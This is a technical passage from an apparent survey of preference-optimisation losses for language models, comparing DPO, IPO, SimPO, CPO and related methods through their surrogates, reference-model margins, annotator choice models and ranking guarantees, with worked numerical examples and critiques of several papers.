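The condition on f′(0) is the calibration condition again. Write ρ for δ − δ_ref. The parabola that approximates the loss near a tie, averaged over the pairs, is

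f(0) + f′(0)β·E[ρ] + ½f″(0)β²·E[ρ²].

The second term, which Tang and colleagues call preference optimisation, rewards any increase in the preferred response's relative probability. The third, which they call offline regularisation, penalises movement away from the reference in either direction, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) likens it to the KL penalty. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| measures the strength of this penalty for a given β. It is 1 for IPO's squared loss and ½ for DPO's logistic loss, so DPO needs twice the β for an equally strong penalty.

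The difference is larger in the software's units. Near the start of training, DPO at β = 0.1 behaves like a squared loss with its minimum at ρ = 20, whereas IPO at β = 0.1 has its minimum at ρ = 5. Switching the loss type in a library without adjusting β therefore also changes the strength of the regularisation by a factor of four.

The expansion is a reliable guide only near the point it is taken around. The exponential and squared losses both have a ratio of 1, but they behaved differently when Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models over a range of β. The squared and squared hinge losses did best near β = 1, while the exponential and logistic losses did best near 10. The slopes of the exponential and logistic losses never reach zero on the right, and Tang and colleagues argue that this tail determines how strongly a loss regularises once the policy has moved.

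Offline regularisation also differs from the KL penalty in which responses it averages over. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence is the gradient of ½ρ² averaged over responses that the policy currently generates. The GPO loss averages over responses in the dataset instead, so a policy can stay near the reference on the dataset but drift from it on other responses. In their summarisation runs, the two quantities rose together when β was large and the policy stayed close to the reference, but were less closely related when β was small. The reward derivation guarantees a KL-penalised optimum only at the global minimum of the loss, so the guarantee doesn't cover a run that stops earlier.

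### Scores, surrogates and margins side by side

*SimPO* (2024) is a variant of DPO without a reference model. It uses a per-token score so that training follows the likelihood the model uses when it generates text. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), CPO had already dropped the reference model and ORPO had already normalised by length.

| Method | Score s(x, y) | Surrogate | Margin or target | Other terms |
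|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β log(π/π_ref) | logistic | none | none |
| IPO | log(π/π_ref) | squared | target 1/(2β) | none |
| SLiC-HF, as published | log π | hinge | margin m, set to 1 | supervised loss, weight λ |
| "Hinge" in software | β log(π/π_ref) | hinge | margin 1 | none |
| SimPO | (β/length)·log π | logistic | margin γ | none |

Margins in different rows are in different units. SLiC-HF's margin of 1 applies to the log-probability of the whole response. A margin of 1 in the software version equals 1/β on that scale, or 10 at β = 0.1. SimPO's γ applies after multiplying by β, so at β = 10 a γ of 4 corresponds to a difference of 0.4 in log-probability per token.

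The table also separates the choice of penalty from the choice of surrogate. The KL penalty produces the logarithm in the score. Mohri and Zhong generalise this penalty to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of distance between policies, and each divergence produces its own score. Their table pairs IPO with squared Euclidean distance, but they also remark that IPO keeps the logarithmic score. The score for squared Euclidean distance is the plain difference π(y|x) − π_ref(y|x), which would usually be around 10⁻²² for a response with a log-probability of −50.

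### Reading a loss as a model of the annotator

DPO's derivation assumed the Bradley-Terry model and IPO's did not, which raises the question of whether each surrogate loss has a matching model of how annotators choose.

Mohri and Zhong propose one. In their Theorem 8.3 they assume that an annotator prefers y_w to y_l with probability

exp(−Φ(Δr)).

The negative logarithm of this probability is Φ(Δr), so minimising the surrogate is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labels. The rest of the proof follows DPO's. Each reward can be written as a score from the optimal policy plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels within a pair, so the loss on rewards becomes a loss on the policy. Mohri and Zhong conclude that, for any convex surrogate, minimising the ranking loss gives the optimal policy for the true reward.

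For the logistic loss, exp(−Φ(u)) = σ(u), which is the Bradley-Terry model. For the other losses, exp(−Φ(u)) is hard to interpret as a preference probability. An annotator who must choose picks one response or the other, so the probabilities for u and −u must sum to 1, and under these losses they generally don't.

| Loss | Sum at u = 0 | Sum at u = 1 | Sum at u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
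| Hinge | 0.74 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Squared (target 1) | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Exponential | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

At u = 1, the hinge loss implies that annotators choose the better response with probability 1 and the worse one with probability 0.14. At u = 3, the squared loss implies that they choose the better response less than 2% of the time. No population of annotators could behave like this, so the theorem's premise can't hold for these losses.

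Dividing each probability by their sum makes them add to one, but the negative logarithm of the result is no longer Φ, because it also includes the logarithm of the sum. For the squared loss, the rescaled probability is exactly σ(4u), so the model is again Bradley-Terry and its negative log-likelihood is a logistic loss.

The theorem holds for any convex loss of the form −log F(u), where F is a probability that satisfies F(u) + F(−u) = 1. The logistic and cumulative normal curves both give such losses. For the hinge and squared losses, only the cancellation still holds. This is the general result that Tang and colleagues had already proved: the policy is optimal for the reward that minimises the surrogate loss, which need not be the reward behind the labels.

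### Abstention and non-convex losses

Where the two probabilities sum to less than 1, there is another way to read the shortfall: some annotators decline to choose. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, build a theory of choice that permits this. Two options may be too different to compare, as with two candidates for a keynote lecture from unrelated fields, yet there may be a chain of intermediate candidates along which people would compare each neighbouring pair. From axioms of this kind they derive

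p(y ≻ y′) = F(u(x, y) − u(x, y′)), with F strictly increasing and F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1,

where u(x, y) is a utility, the counterpart of the reward. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which F is the logistic function and nobody abstains.

SimPO's margin fits this description. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes SimPO's preference model as σ(Δr − γ), so for positive γ the two responses' win probabilities sum to less than 1. With γ = 1 and equal rewards, each response wins 27% of the time and 46% of annotators abstain. However, preference datasets contain no abstentions. If abstaining annotators dropped out, the right likelihood would be the probability of a choice given that the annotator made one, which SimPO's loss doesn't use. The hinge fits only near a tie, since its sum exceeds 1 once u passes about 0.82.

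Zhou and colleagues connect their choice model to the theory of proper losses. A loss for probability forecasts is proper if stating the true probability minimises the forecaster's average loss. In DPO, one proper loss, the logarithmic loss, both underlies the KL penalty and scores the predicted preferences. Zhou and colleagues allow a different proper loss for each role and leave F as a third free choice. Their main theorem constructs a strictly proper loss that links any strictly decreasing surrogate (in the notation used here) to any admissible F. The surrogate need not be convex, but it must keep falling. This excludes IPO's parabola, which rises beyond its target. Read strictly, it also excludes the hinge, which is flat beyond its margin.

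This compatibility doesn't guarantee that training recovers the true preference probability. Suppose the loss is exponential, F is the logistic function, and 80% of annotators prefer the first response. Training on their labels leads to a score difference of 0.69, half the log-odds, which F turns into a predicted preference of 67%. The constructed loss is proper, which would guarantee recovery, but it penalises the two possible outcomes by different formulas. Preference training applies one formula to whichever response won, so the guarantee no longer holds. Recovering 80% requires F(z) = σ(2z), which ties the choice model to the loss again.

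The theorem shows that convexity is convenient for this kind of training, but that no theory of choice requires it. The experimental support is slight so far. In a toy experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared a new family of losses with the exponential loss at three settings, and the new losses won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of the comparisons.

### Leaving the link function unknown

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus keeps the assumption that preferences depend on the reward difference through an increasing function, the link, but treats that function as unknown. If the model can represent the optimal policy, the probability of each label depends on the policy only through an unknown increasing function of δ − δ_ref. This function also absorbs β, so he sets the distance from the reference separately, after training.

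Two of his methods estimate the link during training. One alternates between updating the policy and fitting the best increasing curve to the labels. The other predicts each label from the labels of pairs with similar score differences. The third avoids the link by ranking comparisons against each other. The score difference, first response minus second, should be larger in a comparison that the first response won than in one that it lost. The AUC, the standard measure of how well a score separates two classes, is the share of such pairs of comparisons that are ordered correctly.

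This test is more demanding than the pairwise ranking error, which checks only whether each score difference lies on the right side of zero. Suppose annotators narrowly prefer A to B and overwhelmingly prefer C to D. A policy with a score difference of 5 for A over B and 1 for C over D orders both pairs correctly but reverses the strengths of the preferences, and only the comparison of comparisons penalises this error. Kallus proves that maximising the AUC recovers the true score differences up to an increasing transformation. With a rich enough set of responses, that transformation can only be multiplication by a constant, because differences add up (the difference for A over C is the difference for A over B plus the difference for B over C).

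The AUC is a step function too, so in practice Kallus uses a logistic surrogate. Write sᵢ for δ − δ_ref on the i-th pair, with the winner placed first. DPO, with β set to 1, minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−sᵢ)) over pairs. The new loss, which he calls pairs-of-pairs DPO, minimises the sum of

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ + sⱼ)))

over all combinations of two pairs. The plus sign appears because reversing a pair changes the sign of its score difference. A misordered pair at −2 combined with a correct one at +3 has a positive sum and counts as correct, so a pair's gradient weight depends on the other pairs in the batch.

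Kallus tested the methods on simulated annotators whose choices depart from the logistic curve by an adjustable amount. At the largest departure, a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 56% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 94%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those shares would imply that the second difference is more than eleven times the first. With 1,000 training pairs and ten possible responses, all the methods did well when the curve was logistic. DPO's average reward fell as the departure grew, and pairs-of-pairs DPO, which still uses a logistic surrogate, held up only under small departures. The method that predicts labels from similar pairs did best throughout. A small test with Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model, showed the same decline for DPO, but there pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of the three alternatives. Both tests simulated the departure from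 the logistic curve, so they don't show how far human annotators depart from it.

All three methods still assume the same link for every pair. That assumption would fail if, for instance, annotators judged long answers less carefully than short ones. Kallus instead lets the link differ from pair to pair, as long as the response with the higher reward wins more than half the time. The labels are then enough to infer the sign of each reward difference but, for models as flexible as neural networks, little about its size. Minimising the ranking error, or DPO's logistic surrogate for it, is still a sensible aim. The resulting policy is optimal for some reward that orders the pairs correctly, but it may not be optimal for the annotators' actual reward.

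## The reference model as a margin that can be negative

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through δ − δ_ref, so it compares the policy's gap on each pair with the reference model's. δ_ref therefore plays the role of the margin in a ranking loss. SLiC-HF uses a margin of 1 for every pair, whereas DPO's margin varies between pairs and is negative when the reference model ranks the pair incorrectly.

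### DPO as a smoothed hinge

To see the margin, divide the DPO loss by β and let β grow:

(1/β)·log(1 + e^(−β(δ − δ_ref))) → max(0, δ_ref − δ).

When β is large and δ is above δ_ref, the exponential vanishes and the loss goes to zero. If δ is below δ_ref, the exponential is much larger than 1, so the logarithm is about β(δ_ref − δ), and dividing by β leaves δ_ref − δ. The limit is a hinge that reaches zero once the policy's gap matches the reference's. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this and describes DPO as soft margin ranking with a target margin of δ_ref.

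If the reference model assigns a log-probability of −60 to the preferred response and −50 to the dispreferred one, the margin is −10. When training raises the margin to −6 at β = 0.1, the DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.51, although the dispreferred response is still about 400 times as likely as the preferred one. The loss is 0.31 when the two responses are equally likely, so more than half of the possible reduction in loss comes before the preferred response becomes the more likely one.

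The hinge only roughly approximates the DPO loss at β = 0.1. The hinge and the DPO loss divided by β differ most at δ = δ_ref, by log 2/β, which is 6.9 at β = 0.1 and 0.07 at β = 10. At β = 0.1, the gradient weight is still 0.27 when a pair is 10 units past its margin, so training doesn't stop there. If 80% of annotators prefer the first response and δ_ref = −10, the DPO loss is lowest at δ = 3.9 for β = 0.1 and at δ = −9.9 for β = 10. The hinge is accurate only when β is so large that the labels hardly move the policy from the reference model.

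### Separate weights for the policy and the reference

Kyunghyun Cho reached the same reading in 2024. In *Continued musing on DPO* he gives the reference its own coefficient, written β_ref here, and replaces the logistic loss with a hinge:

max(0, β_ref·δ_ref − β·δ).

He uses a second coefficient because a reference model's confidence can change without changing its ranking. Squaring all of a model's probabilities and rescaling them leaves every pair in the same order but doubles every log-probability gap, so −10 becomes −20. With a single β, this changes the margin the policy needs to reach a given DPO loss. A separate β_ref can undo the change.

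The loss is zero once δ reaches (β_ref/β)·δ_ref. Cho tabulates when a pair contributes to learning at the two extremes:

| Policy's order | Reference's order | β_ref very large | β_ref = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | no learning | learning |
| wrong | right | learning | learning |
| right | wrong | no learning | no learning |
| right | right | learning | no learning |

Training usually starts with the policy as a copy of the reference, so only the first and last rows apply then. With a large β_ref, the hinge loss widens gaps that are already correct and does nothing to pairs in the wrong order. Cho calls this a weird way to regularise a model.

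DPO sets β_ref = β, the boundary between the two regimes. For a policy that copies the reference, the hinge equals max(0, (β_ref − β)·δ_ref), which is zero on every pair when the coefficients are equal. Cho concludes that the hinge version would learn almost nothing, and says the original DPO loss would also start "very close to zero", with very little learning.

The addition is a mistake. The logistic loss at the start is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair, and as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, every pair has a gradient weight of one half. Dividing the loss by β can make its value small, but the slope with respect to δ is still one half. Under the logistic loss with two coefficients, the initial weight is σ((β_ref − β)·δ_ref), which gives a graded version of Cho's table. For β = 0.1:

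| β_ref | δ_ref = −50 | δ_ref = −10 | δ_ref = 10 | δ_ref = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

So DPO doesn't begin by favouring the pairs that the reference already ranks correctly. That bias needs β_ref above β.

The two-coefficient logistic loss also has a reward derivation of its own. Raising the reference's probabilities to the power β_ref/β and rescaling them gives a flatter or sharper reference model, and the KL-penalised optimum for that reference is

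δ* = (β_ref/β)·δ_ref + Δr/β.

With Δr = 1 and β = 0.1, halving β_ref moves the optimum for the running pair from 0 to 5.

### A constant margin

SimPO, the reference-free method that Cho mentions at the end of his post, sets the same positive margin for every pair, a difference of γ/β in average log-probability per token. *SimPO* recommends β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, which gives a margin between 0.2 and 0.75 per token. In its experiments, increasing the margin improved the generated text up to a point and then made it worse.

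If the responses in the running example have 48 and 40 tokens, the gap of −10 comes entirely from length, and the pair starts tied under SimPO. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the pair's sigmoid weight is 0.73, and it falls to one half when the difference reaches 0.5 per token. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) observes that the loss keeps widening the difference after the order is right, until the difference reaches γ/β. With a logistic curve, the loss continues to widen the difference beyond that point, but more weakly.

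*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes such methods in one form, −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ₀), where r_w and r_l are the rewards the method assigns to the two responses. This form also covers ODPO, which keeps DPO's reward and subtracts an offset γ₀. The required gap is then δ_ref + γ₀/β, so at β = 0.1 an offset of 1 raises the margin in the running example from −10 to 0.

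*AlphaDPO* (2024) interprets SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This interpretation holds because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the uniform model gives each token a log-probability of −10.8, which cancels when one response's average is subtracted from the other's. If the log-probabilities were summed instead, the uniform reference would contribute a margin of −87 for responses of 48 and 40 tokens. *ξ-DPO* (2026) warns that simply deleting the reference from DPO unbalances the preferred and dispreferred responses, and presents SimPO's margin as a way to constrain the reward gap.

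### Does DPO assume a well-ordered optimum?

Yang and colleagues base a stronger criticism on the negative margin. They compare DPO with the two-stage route, which they call RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The optimal policy for RLHF's reward objective has the gap δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β. When δ_ref is below −Δr/β, this gap is negative and the optimal policy still favours the dispreferred response. They argue that DPO's derivation tacitly assumes this never happens, and state a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ* is positive on every pair in the data.

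The derivation doesn't require δ* to be positive, because replacing Δr with β(δ* − δ_ref) is valid whatever the signs. For example, if δ_ref = −10, Δr = 1 and β = 0.5, the reward objective has its optimum at δ* = −8, and so does DPO given enough Bradley-Terry labels.

According to a clarification in the paper's appendices, the substitution holds for either sign of δ*, but the two objectives have different optima. The DPO loss always falls as δ rises, so its optimum is infinite, while the reward optimum is finite and may be negative. This is true if the pair is always labelled with the same winner, but then DPO's optimum is infinite whatever the sign of δ*. For a well-ordered pair with δ_ref = 10 and the same reward and β, the reward optimum is 12 and DPO's is still infinite.

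The proof of the theorem treats the labels differently in its two halves. The argument that the objectives agree when δ* is positive relies on the reward optimum reproducing the preference probabilities, so some labels must go each way. The argument that they disagree when δ* is negative is that slightly widening the gap on one pair lowers the loss. This is certain only if no label goes the other way, and in that case the same step would also imply disagreement on pairs where δ* is positive, contrary to the theorem.

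One-sided labels are common, so the infinite optimum matters in practice. A reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit the same labels exactly, so this isn't specific to DPO.

Yang and colleagues also say that RLHF optimises absolute alignment with human preferences, while DPO optimises only an advantage over the reference. But in another appendix they note that RLHF ends up favouring y_l under the same condition, and they call this the optimal trade-off between reward and KL penalty. The diagram on their conference poster likewise marks the failure as the point where the RLHF optimum stops favouring y_w. Their inequality is therefore best read as a test of the KL-penalised objective, which DPO shares. It identifies the pairs on which that objective, at a given β, preserves the reference's mistake.

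Other work finds differences between the objectives that don't depend on the sign of δ*. Kong et al. argue in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that unavoidable training constraints can obscure the equivalence. *C2-DPO* derives the DPO loss from a problem that applies the KL penalty only to responses in the dataset.

### How many pairs fail the test

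For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues find that 45.5% of preference pairs fail the inequality at β = 0.1. The reference gaps have a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term Δr/β averages only 0.20, so whether a pair fails depends almost entirely on whether the reference model ranks it incorrectly. In three other models that they deliberately made worse, 53.2%, 56.9% and 60.1% of the pairs have negative reference gaps, and 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0% fail the inequality.

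The reward term seems to be small because of its units. An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02, and under the Bradley-Terry model annotators would then choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. If the typical reward difference were 1, the threshold would be −10 instead of −0.2, and the failure rate would be about 37% for roughly normally distributed gaps. The gaps are also sums over whole responses, so differences in length add to them.

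### Falling loss and fading gradients

Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" as the policies with

δ_ref < δ < 0.

Such a policy has improved on the reference but still has the pair in the wrong order. The running pair, at −6, is in this region. The region exists whenever δ_ref is negative, and any pair that moves gradually from the wrong order to the right one passes through it. If the optimum of the reward objective, δ*, is also negative, it lies in this region.

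They claim that DPO can get trapped there because its gradient fades. They write that the gradient is small when δ_ref is very negative, but at the start of training its weight is one half for any δ_ref. What shrinks it is the distance a pair has travelled. The weight at the moment when the two responses become equally likely is σ(β·δ_ref):

| δ_ref | Loss at δ = 0 | Weight at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
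| −10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| −47 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| −100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

These figures are for β = 0.1, and −47 is about one standard deviation in the Llama data. The obstacle is mild for the first pair and severe for the last. If a pair moved at a speed proportional to its weight, it would take about 8,000 times as long to climb from −100 to zero as from −10. A pair that starts at −100 slows down within a few tens of units of its starting point rather than near zero, so pairs shouldn't pile up just below the boundary, although the paper suggests they do.

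The fading is less of a defect because the weight is also the probability, under the policy's implied reward, that an annotator would pick the rejected response. If a policy has moved a pair from −100 to zero at β = 0.1, its implied reward difference is 10, which corresponds to 99.995% of annotators preferring y_w. If the true share is 73%, the DPO loss is lowest at −90, and moving the pair further, to zero, would make the predictions worse. To reverse the order at a reward difference of 1, one can lower β to 0.01, which makes the weight at zero 0.27 again, but this also weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model everywhere else.

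With single labels there is no such balance, and how far training moves a pair's log-probability gap depends on the learning rate, training time and what the model learns from other pairs. Many pairs stay misordered. *SimPO* reports that after DPO only about half the training pairs were in the right order by average log-probability.

### Two losses with an added margin

Yang and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, constrained preference optimisation or CPO, has the same initials as an older method without a reference model, but is unrelated to it. It adds a bonus to the reward objective, κ times the average of δ over the preference pairs (the paper writes γ for κ). At the optimum,

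Δr = β(δ* − δ_ref) − κ·(1/π*(y_w|x) + 1/π*(y_l|x)).

The reciprocals appear because the bonus contains logarithms of probabilities, and the derivative of log π is 1/π. Since π* is unknown, CPO puts π_ref in its place, and the loss becomes

−log σ(β(δ − δ_ref) − κ·(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))).

For whole responses, these reciprocals are very large: log-probabilities of −60 and −50 give 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²¹. With κ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments, the margin would be about 3 × 10²⁵, and the gradient weight would be 1 on every pair throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found that this unweighted update could make a language model degenerate. Below a log-probability of about −89, the reciprocal is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

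The paper gives inconsistent accounts of this quantity. Its algorithm computes the reciprocals, and the text describes the extra work as two divisions and an addition per pair. One appendix offers a constant margin instead, but obtains it by averaging the same reciprocals. The proof that CPO approximates a hinge uses a margin of 2κ, with no reciprocals. At β = 0.1 and κ = 0.25, this would raise the required gap by 5, to −5 for the running pair. The proof also lets β grow while κ stays fixed, so the correction 2κ/β goes to zero and the limit is the same hinge as DPO's.

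Another appendix bounds the error from replacing π* with π_ref if κ is small. If the least likely response has a log-probability of −60 and β is 0.1, κ has to be below 2 × 10⁻²⁸. For any such κ, the margin adds at most 0.37 to the required gap, far too little to correct a pair at −10.

The experiments suggest that the margin was a moderate number. Raising κ from 0.15 to 0.20 increased CPO's win rate on one benchmark from 20.9% to 27.1%. The literal formula would have given every pair a weight of 1 in both runs, so the win rates should have been nearly the same. The paper doesn't describe how the margin was computed for long responses.

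The second correction, E-CPOC (conservative explicitly constrained preference optimisation), is easier to interpret. It starts from the reward objective with a hard constraint that δ be at least m, a positive number, on every preference pair. The exact solution involves the unknown reward difference, so the method sets that difference to zero, which gives the largest correction. Apart from some smoothing, the loss is

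−log σ(β(δ − max(δ_ref, m))).

This is DPO with any reference gap below m replaced by m. With m = 1, the running pair's margin rises from −10 to 1, and a pair with a reference gap of 10 keeps its margin of 10. The gradient weight at a tie is 0.52 for any pair whose reference gap is below 1, including one at −100.

The constraint assumes that every label agrees with the true reward. Yang and colleagues say that the Bradley-Terry model guarantees this, but under that model, when two responses differ in reward by 1, 27% of labels favour the one with the lower reward. If two annotators disagree about a pair, the constraint requires δ to be at least m and at most −m, and no policy can satisfy both.

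### Results on Llama-3-8B

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CPO and nine other methods. They tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions and a win rate that corrects for answer length. In both benchmarks, a judge model compares the trained model's answers with a baseline's.

| Method | Arena-Hard win rate | 90% interval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
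|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 19.2% | 17.8–20.7 | 13.5% |
| DPO | 28.9% | 27.2–30.4 | 25.1% |
| SimPO | 30.0% | 27.3–32.3 | 25.9% |
| CPO | 32.6% | 30.7–35.0 | 26.6% |

On Arena-Hard, CPO's interval lies just above DPO's and overlaps SimPO's. The AlpacaEval differences are no larger than the expected sampling error, which is about 1.5 points for each score with 805 questions. The baselines are also much weaker than in *SimPO*, where the same starting model scored 26.0% on the length-controlled measure, DPO 40.3% and SimPO 44.7%. Even the starting model's score differs by a factor of two, so the evaluations must have differed, and CPO's 26.6% doesn't show how it would compare with a well-tuned DPO or SimPO.

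A second experiment tests the role of the reference more directly. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data to make three deliberately bad references, then ran DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, against 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. These gaps are large enough to suggest that an added margin helps when the reference is poor. The experiment doesn't show that the margin has to take CPO's form, because it didn't include DPO with a smaller β or with a constant offset.

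There are no experiments with E-CPOC. The closest is a baseline that raises negative reference gaps to zero before applying the DPO loss, which is E-CPOC with m = 0 and no smoothing. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. If negative margins were the main problem, this baseline should have done well. The paper presents the result as evidence for CPO's adaptive margin, but without knowing how large that margin was, we can't tell what caused the difference.

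### Reasons to keep the reference in the margin

The reference gap can be negative even when the model usually gives good answers. Suppose a model gives a good answer 90% of the time, spread evenly over a thousand wordings, and a bad answer 10% of the time, always in the same words. Each good wording has a probability of 0.0009 and the bad one 0.1, so every preference pair from this model has a gap of −4.7. Length has the same effect, as in the running example. A reference-dependent margin subtracts such differences, which are unrelated to what the annotator judged.

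Without that subtraction, training concentrates on them. In the table for the two-coefficient loss, setting β_ref to zero gives pairs at −50 a weight of 0.99 and pairs at 50 a weight of 0.01. Much of the update would then make long or unusually worded texts more probable than short, common ones. Averaging over tokens, as SimPO does, removes most of the length effect but leaves the effect of wording.

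The reference also keeps the policy from drifting too far from it. A constant margin doesn't do this, so *SimPO* relies on a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of pretrained models, which kept the KL divergence low in its experiments. Yang and colleagues object that SimPO can no longer be said to optimise a KL-penalised reward.

Several methods keep the reference but limit its influence. *AlphaDPO* argues that the reference may not separate preferred from dispreferred responses, but still uses it in the margin. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes that margin as adapting to an interpolation between the policy's behaviour and the reference's. Cho's β_ref, set between zero and β, shrinks every reference gap by the same factor, while E-CPOC changes only the gaps below its floor.

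None of these methods take into account why a gap is negative. A gap of −10 may arise because the better answer is eight tokens longer, or because the reference model has learned something false and gives it high probability. DPO trains for the same relative improvement in both cases. A final gap of −6 is harmless if it comes from length, but if it comes from a false belief, the model still gives the false answer about 400 times as often as the true one in the pair.

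## When minimising the loss gives the right order

A low DPO loss helps with ranking only if it implies that most pairs are in the right order. The implication holds for a predictor that can treat every pair separately. DPO gives each response one score and predicts the order of a pair from the difference, so its predictions for different pairs constrain each other. Most of the failures to rank correctly at low loss come from this constraint, and they persist even with unlimited labels.

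### A predictor free to judge each pair

Wills and colleagues start with a function f(x, y, y′) that takes a prompt and two responses and returns any real number, where a positive number means that y should win. Its logistic risk, L(f), is the average logistic loss over the population of prompts, pairs and labels. Since the value of f on one pair doesn't restrict its value on any other, minimising the risk sets f on each pair to the log-odds that y is preferred, which are positive when y is more likely to win. Every minimiser of the logistic risk therefore maximises relative accuracy. This is classification calibration applied to pairs of responses, and Wills and colleagues don't present it as new.

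No real training run reaches the minimum, so they also bound the damage from stopping short. Write P(f) for the relative accuracy, and P* and L* for the best accuracy and the lowest risk that any f can reach. Then

P* − P(f) ≤ √2 · √(L(f) − L*).

An excess risk of 0.01 allows an accuracy shortfall of up to 0.14. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, the excess risk has to be below 0.00005.

To prove the bound, let q = σ(f) be the predicted preference probability. The excess loss on a pair is the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with means η and q. By Pinsker's inequality, |η − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. If the model predicts the wrong order, ½ lies between η and q, so the accuracy lost, |2η − 1|, is at most 2|η − q|. These two inequalities give the bound for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it because the square root is concave.

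The square-root bound is nearly exact when opinions are close to evenly split. Suppose 57% of annotators prefer the first response in every pair, and the predictor ranks every pair the wrong way round by a very small margin. Its accuracy is 43% instead of 57%, a shortfall of 0.14, but its excess risk is only 0.0098. An untrained policy has a loss of 0.693 on these pairs and a perfect one has 0.683, so training can lower the loss by only about 0.01. With one label per pair, L* is unknown, so we can't tell from the training loss alone how large the excess is.

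### Judgements that must be differences of scores

DPO restricts f to the form s(x, y) − s(x, y′). Differences of this kind cancel around any triangle of responses:

f(x, y₁, y₂) + f(x, y₂, y₃) + f(x, y₃, y₁) = 0.

For a general f, Wills and colleagues call the left-hand side the curl. Their triangle-curl is the average of its square over three responses drawn independently from the same source as the dataset's responses. The triangle-curl of the true log-odds is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The cancellation above shows that Bradley-Terry preferences give zero curl. Conversely, if the curl is zero on every triangle, we can fix any response y₀ and define s(x, y) as the log-odds of y against y₀. Because the curl is zero on the triangle formed by y, y′ and y₀, the log-odds of y against y′ equal s(x, y) − s(x, y′), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

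A larger network can compute a more complicated score, but it still assigns one number to each response, so the differences between scores still sum to zero around any triangle of responses. Wills and colleagues make this precise by splitting the excess risk into two parts. The first measures how well the network can approximate the best possible scores, and for ReLU networks it shrinks towards zero as they get wider and deeper. The second depends only on the annotators and is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. They also prove that if both the predicted and the true preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the excess risk has a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, which applies however large the network is.

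Neither bound covers unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data to future work, so it isn't known how high the floor is for real annotators.

### Three responses

Suppose every pair among three responses to one prompt is compared equally often, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6. These preferences give a consistent order, but no scores fit all three probabilities. The log-odds are 0.41 for each pair, so A would have to score 0.41 above B, B 0.41 above C, and A only 0.41 above C.

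By symmetry, the logistic fit has equal gaps between neighbours. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives σ(t) + σ(2t) = 1.2, where t is the gap, so t ≈ 0.27. The fit therefore predicts that A beats B 57% of the time and beats C 63% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but the order is right and relative accuracy is 60%, the best possible.

If the last preference is reversed, so that C beats A with probability 0.6, the preferences form a cycle and the fit is a three-way tie. Under both DPO and IPO, the policy then stays at the reference on these responses. No ranking agrees with all three preferences, but any strict order that follows two of them has an accuracy of 53%, against 50% for the tie.

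| Share preferring A to B, B to C, A to C | Curl of the log-odds | Fitted scores of A, B, C | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 69% | 0 | 0.41, 0, −0.41 | correct |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.41 | 0.27, 0, −0.27 | correct |
| 60%, 60%, 40% | 1.22 | 0, 0, 0 | tie |
| 51%, 90%, 60% | 1.83 | 0.16, 0.58, −0.74 | B above A |

The first row follows the Bradley-Terry model. In the second and third rows, the excess risk per pair is 0.0022 and 0.020, just below the triangle-curl upper bounds of 0.0023 and 0.021.

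The last row is more worrying than the cycle because its majorities are consistent, with A ahead of B and B ahead of C, yet it has the largest curl in the table and the fit puts B first. So triangle-curl determines how far the logistic risk stays above its minimum, but not whether the fit preserves the majority order.

### What the fit recovers instead

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the fit when no scores match the preferences. They prove that minimising the logistic loss is the same as minimising

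the average, over compared pairs, of KL(true preference probability ‖ fitted probability),

where each pair counts in proportion to how often the dataset compares it. The fit is thus the closest Bradley-Terry model to the annotators, and "closest" depends on which comparisons someone chose to collect. If the preferences do follow the model, and the scores are flexible enough, the weights don't matter, because one set of scores brings every term to zero.

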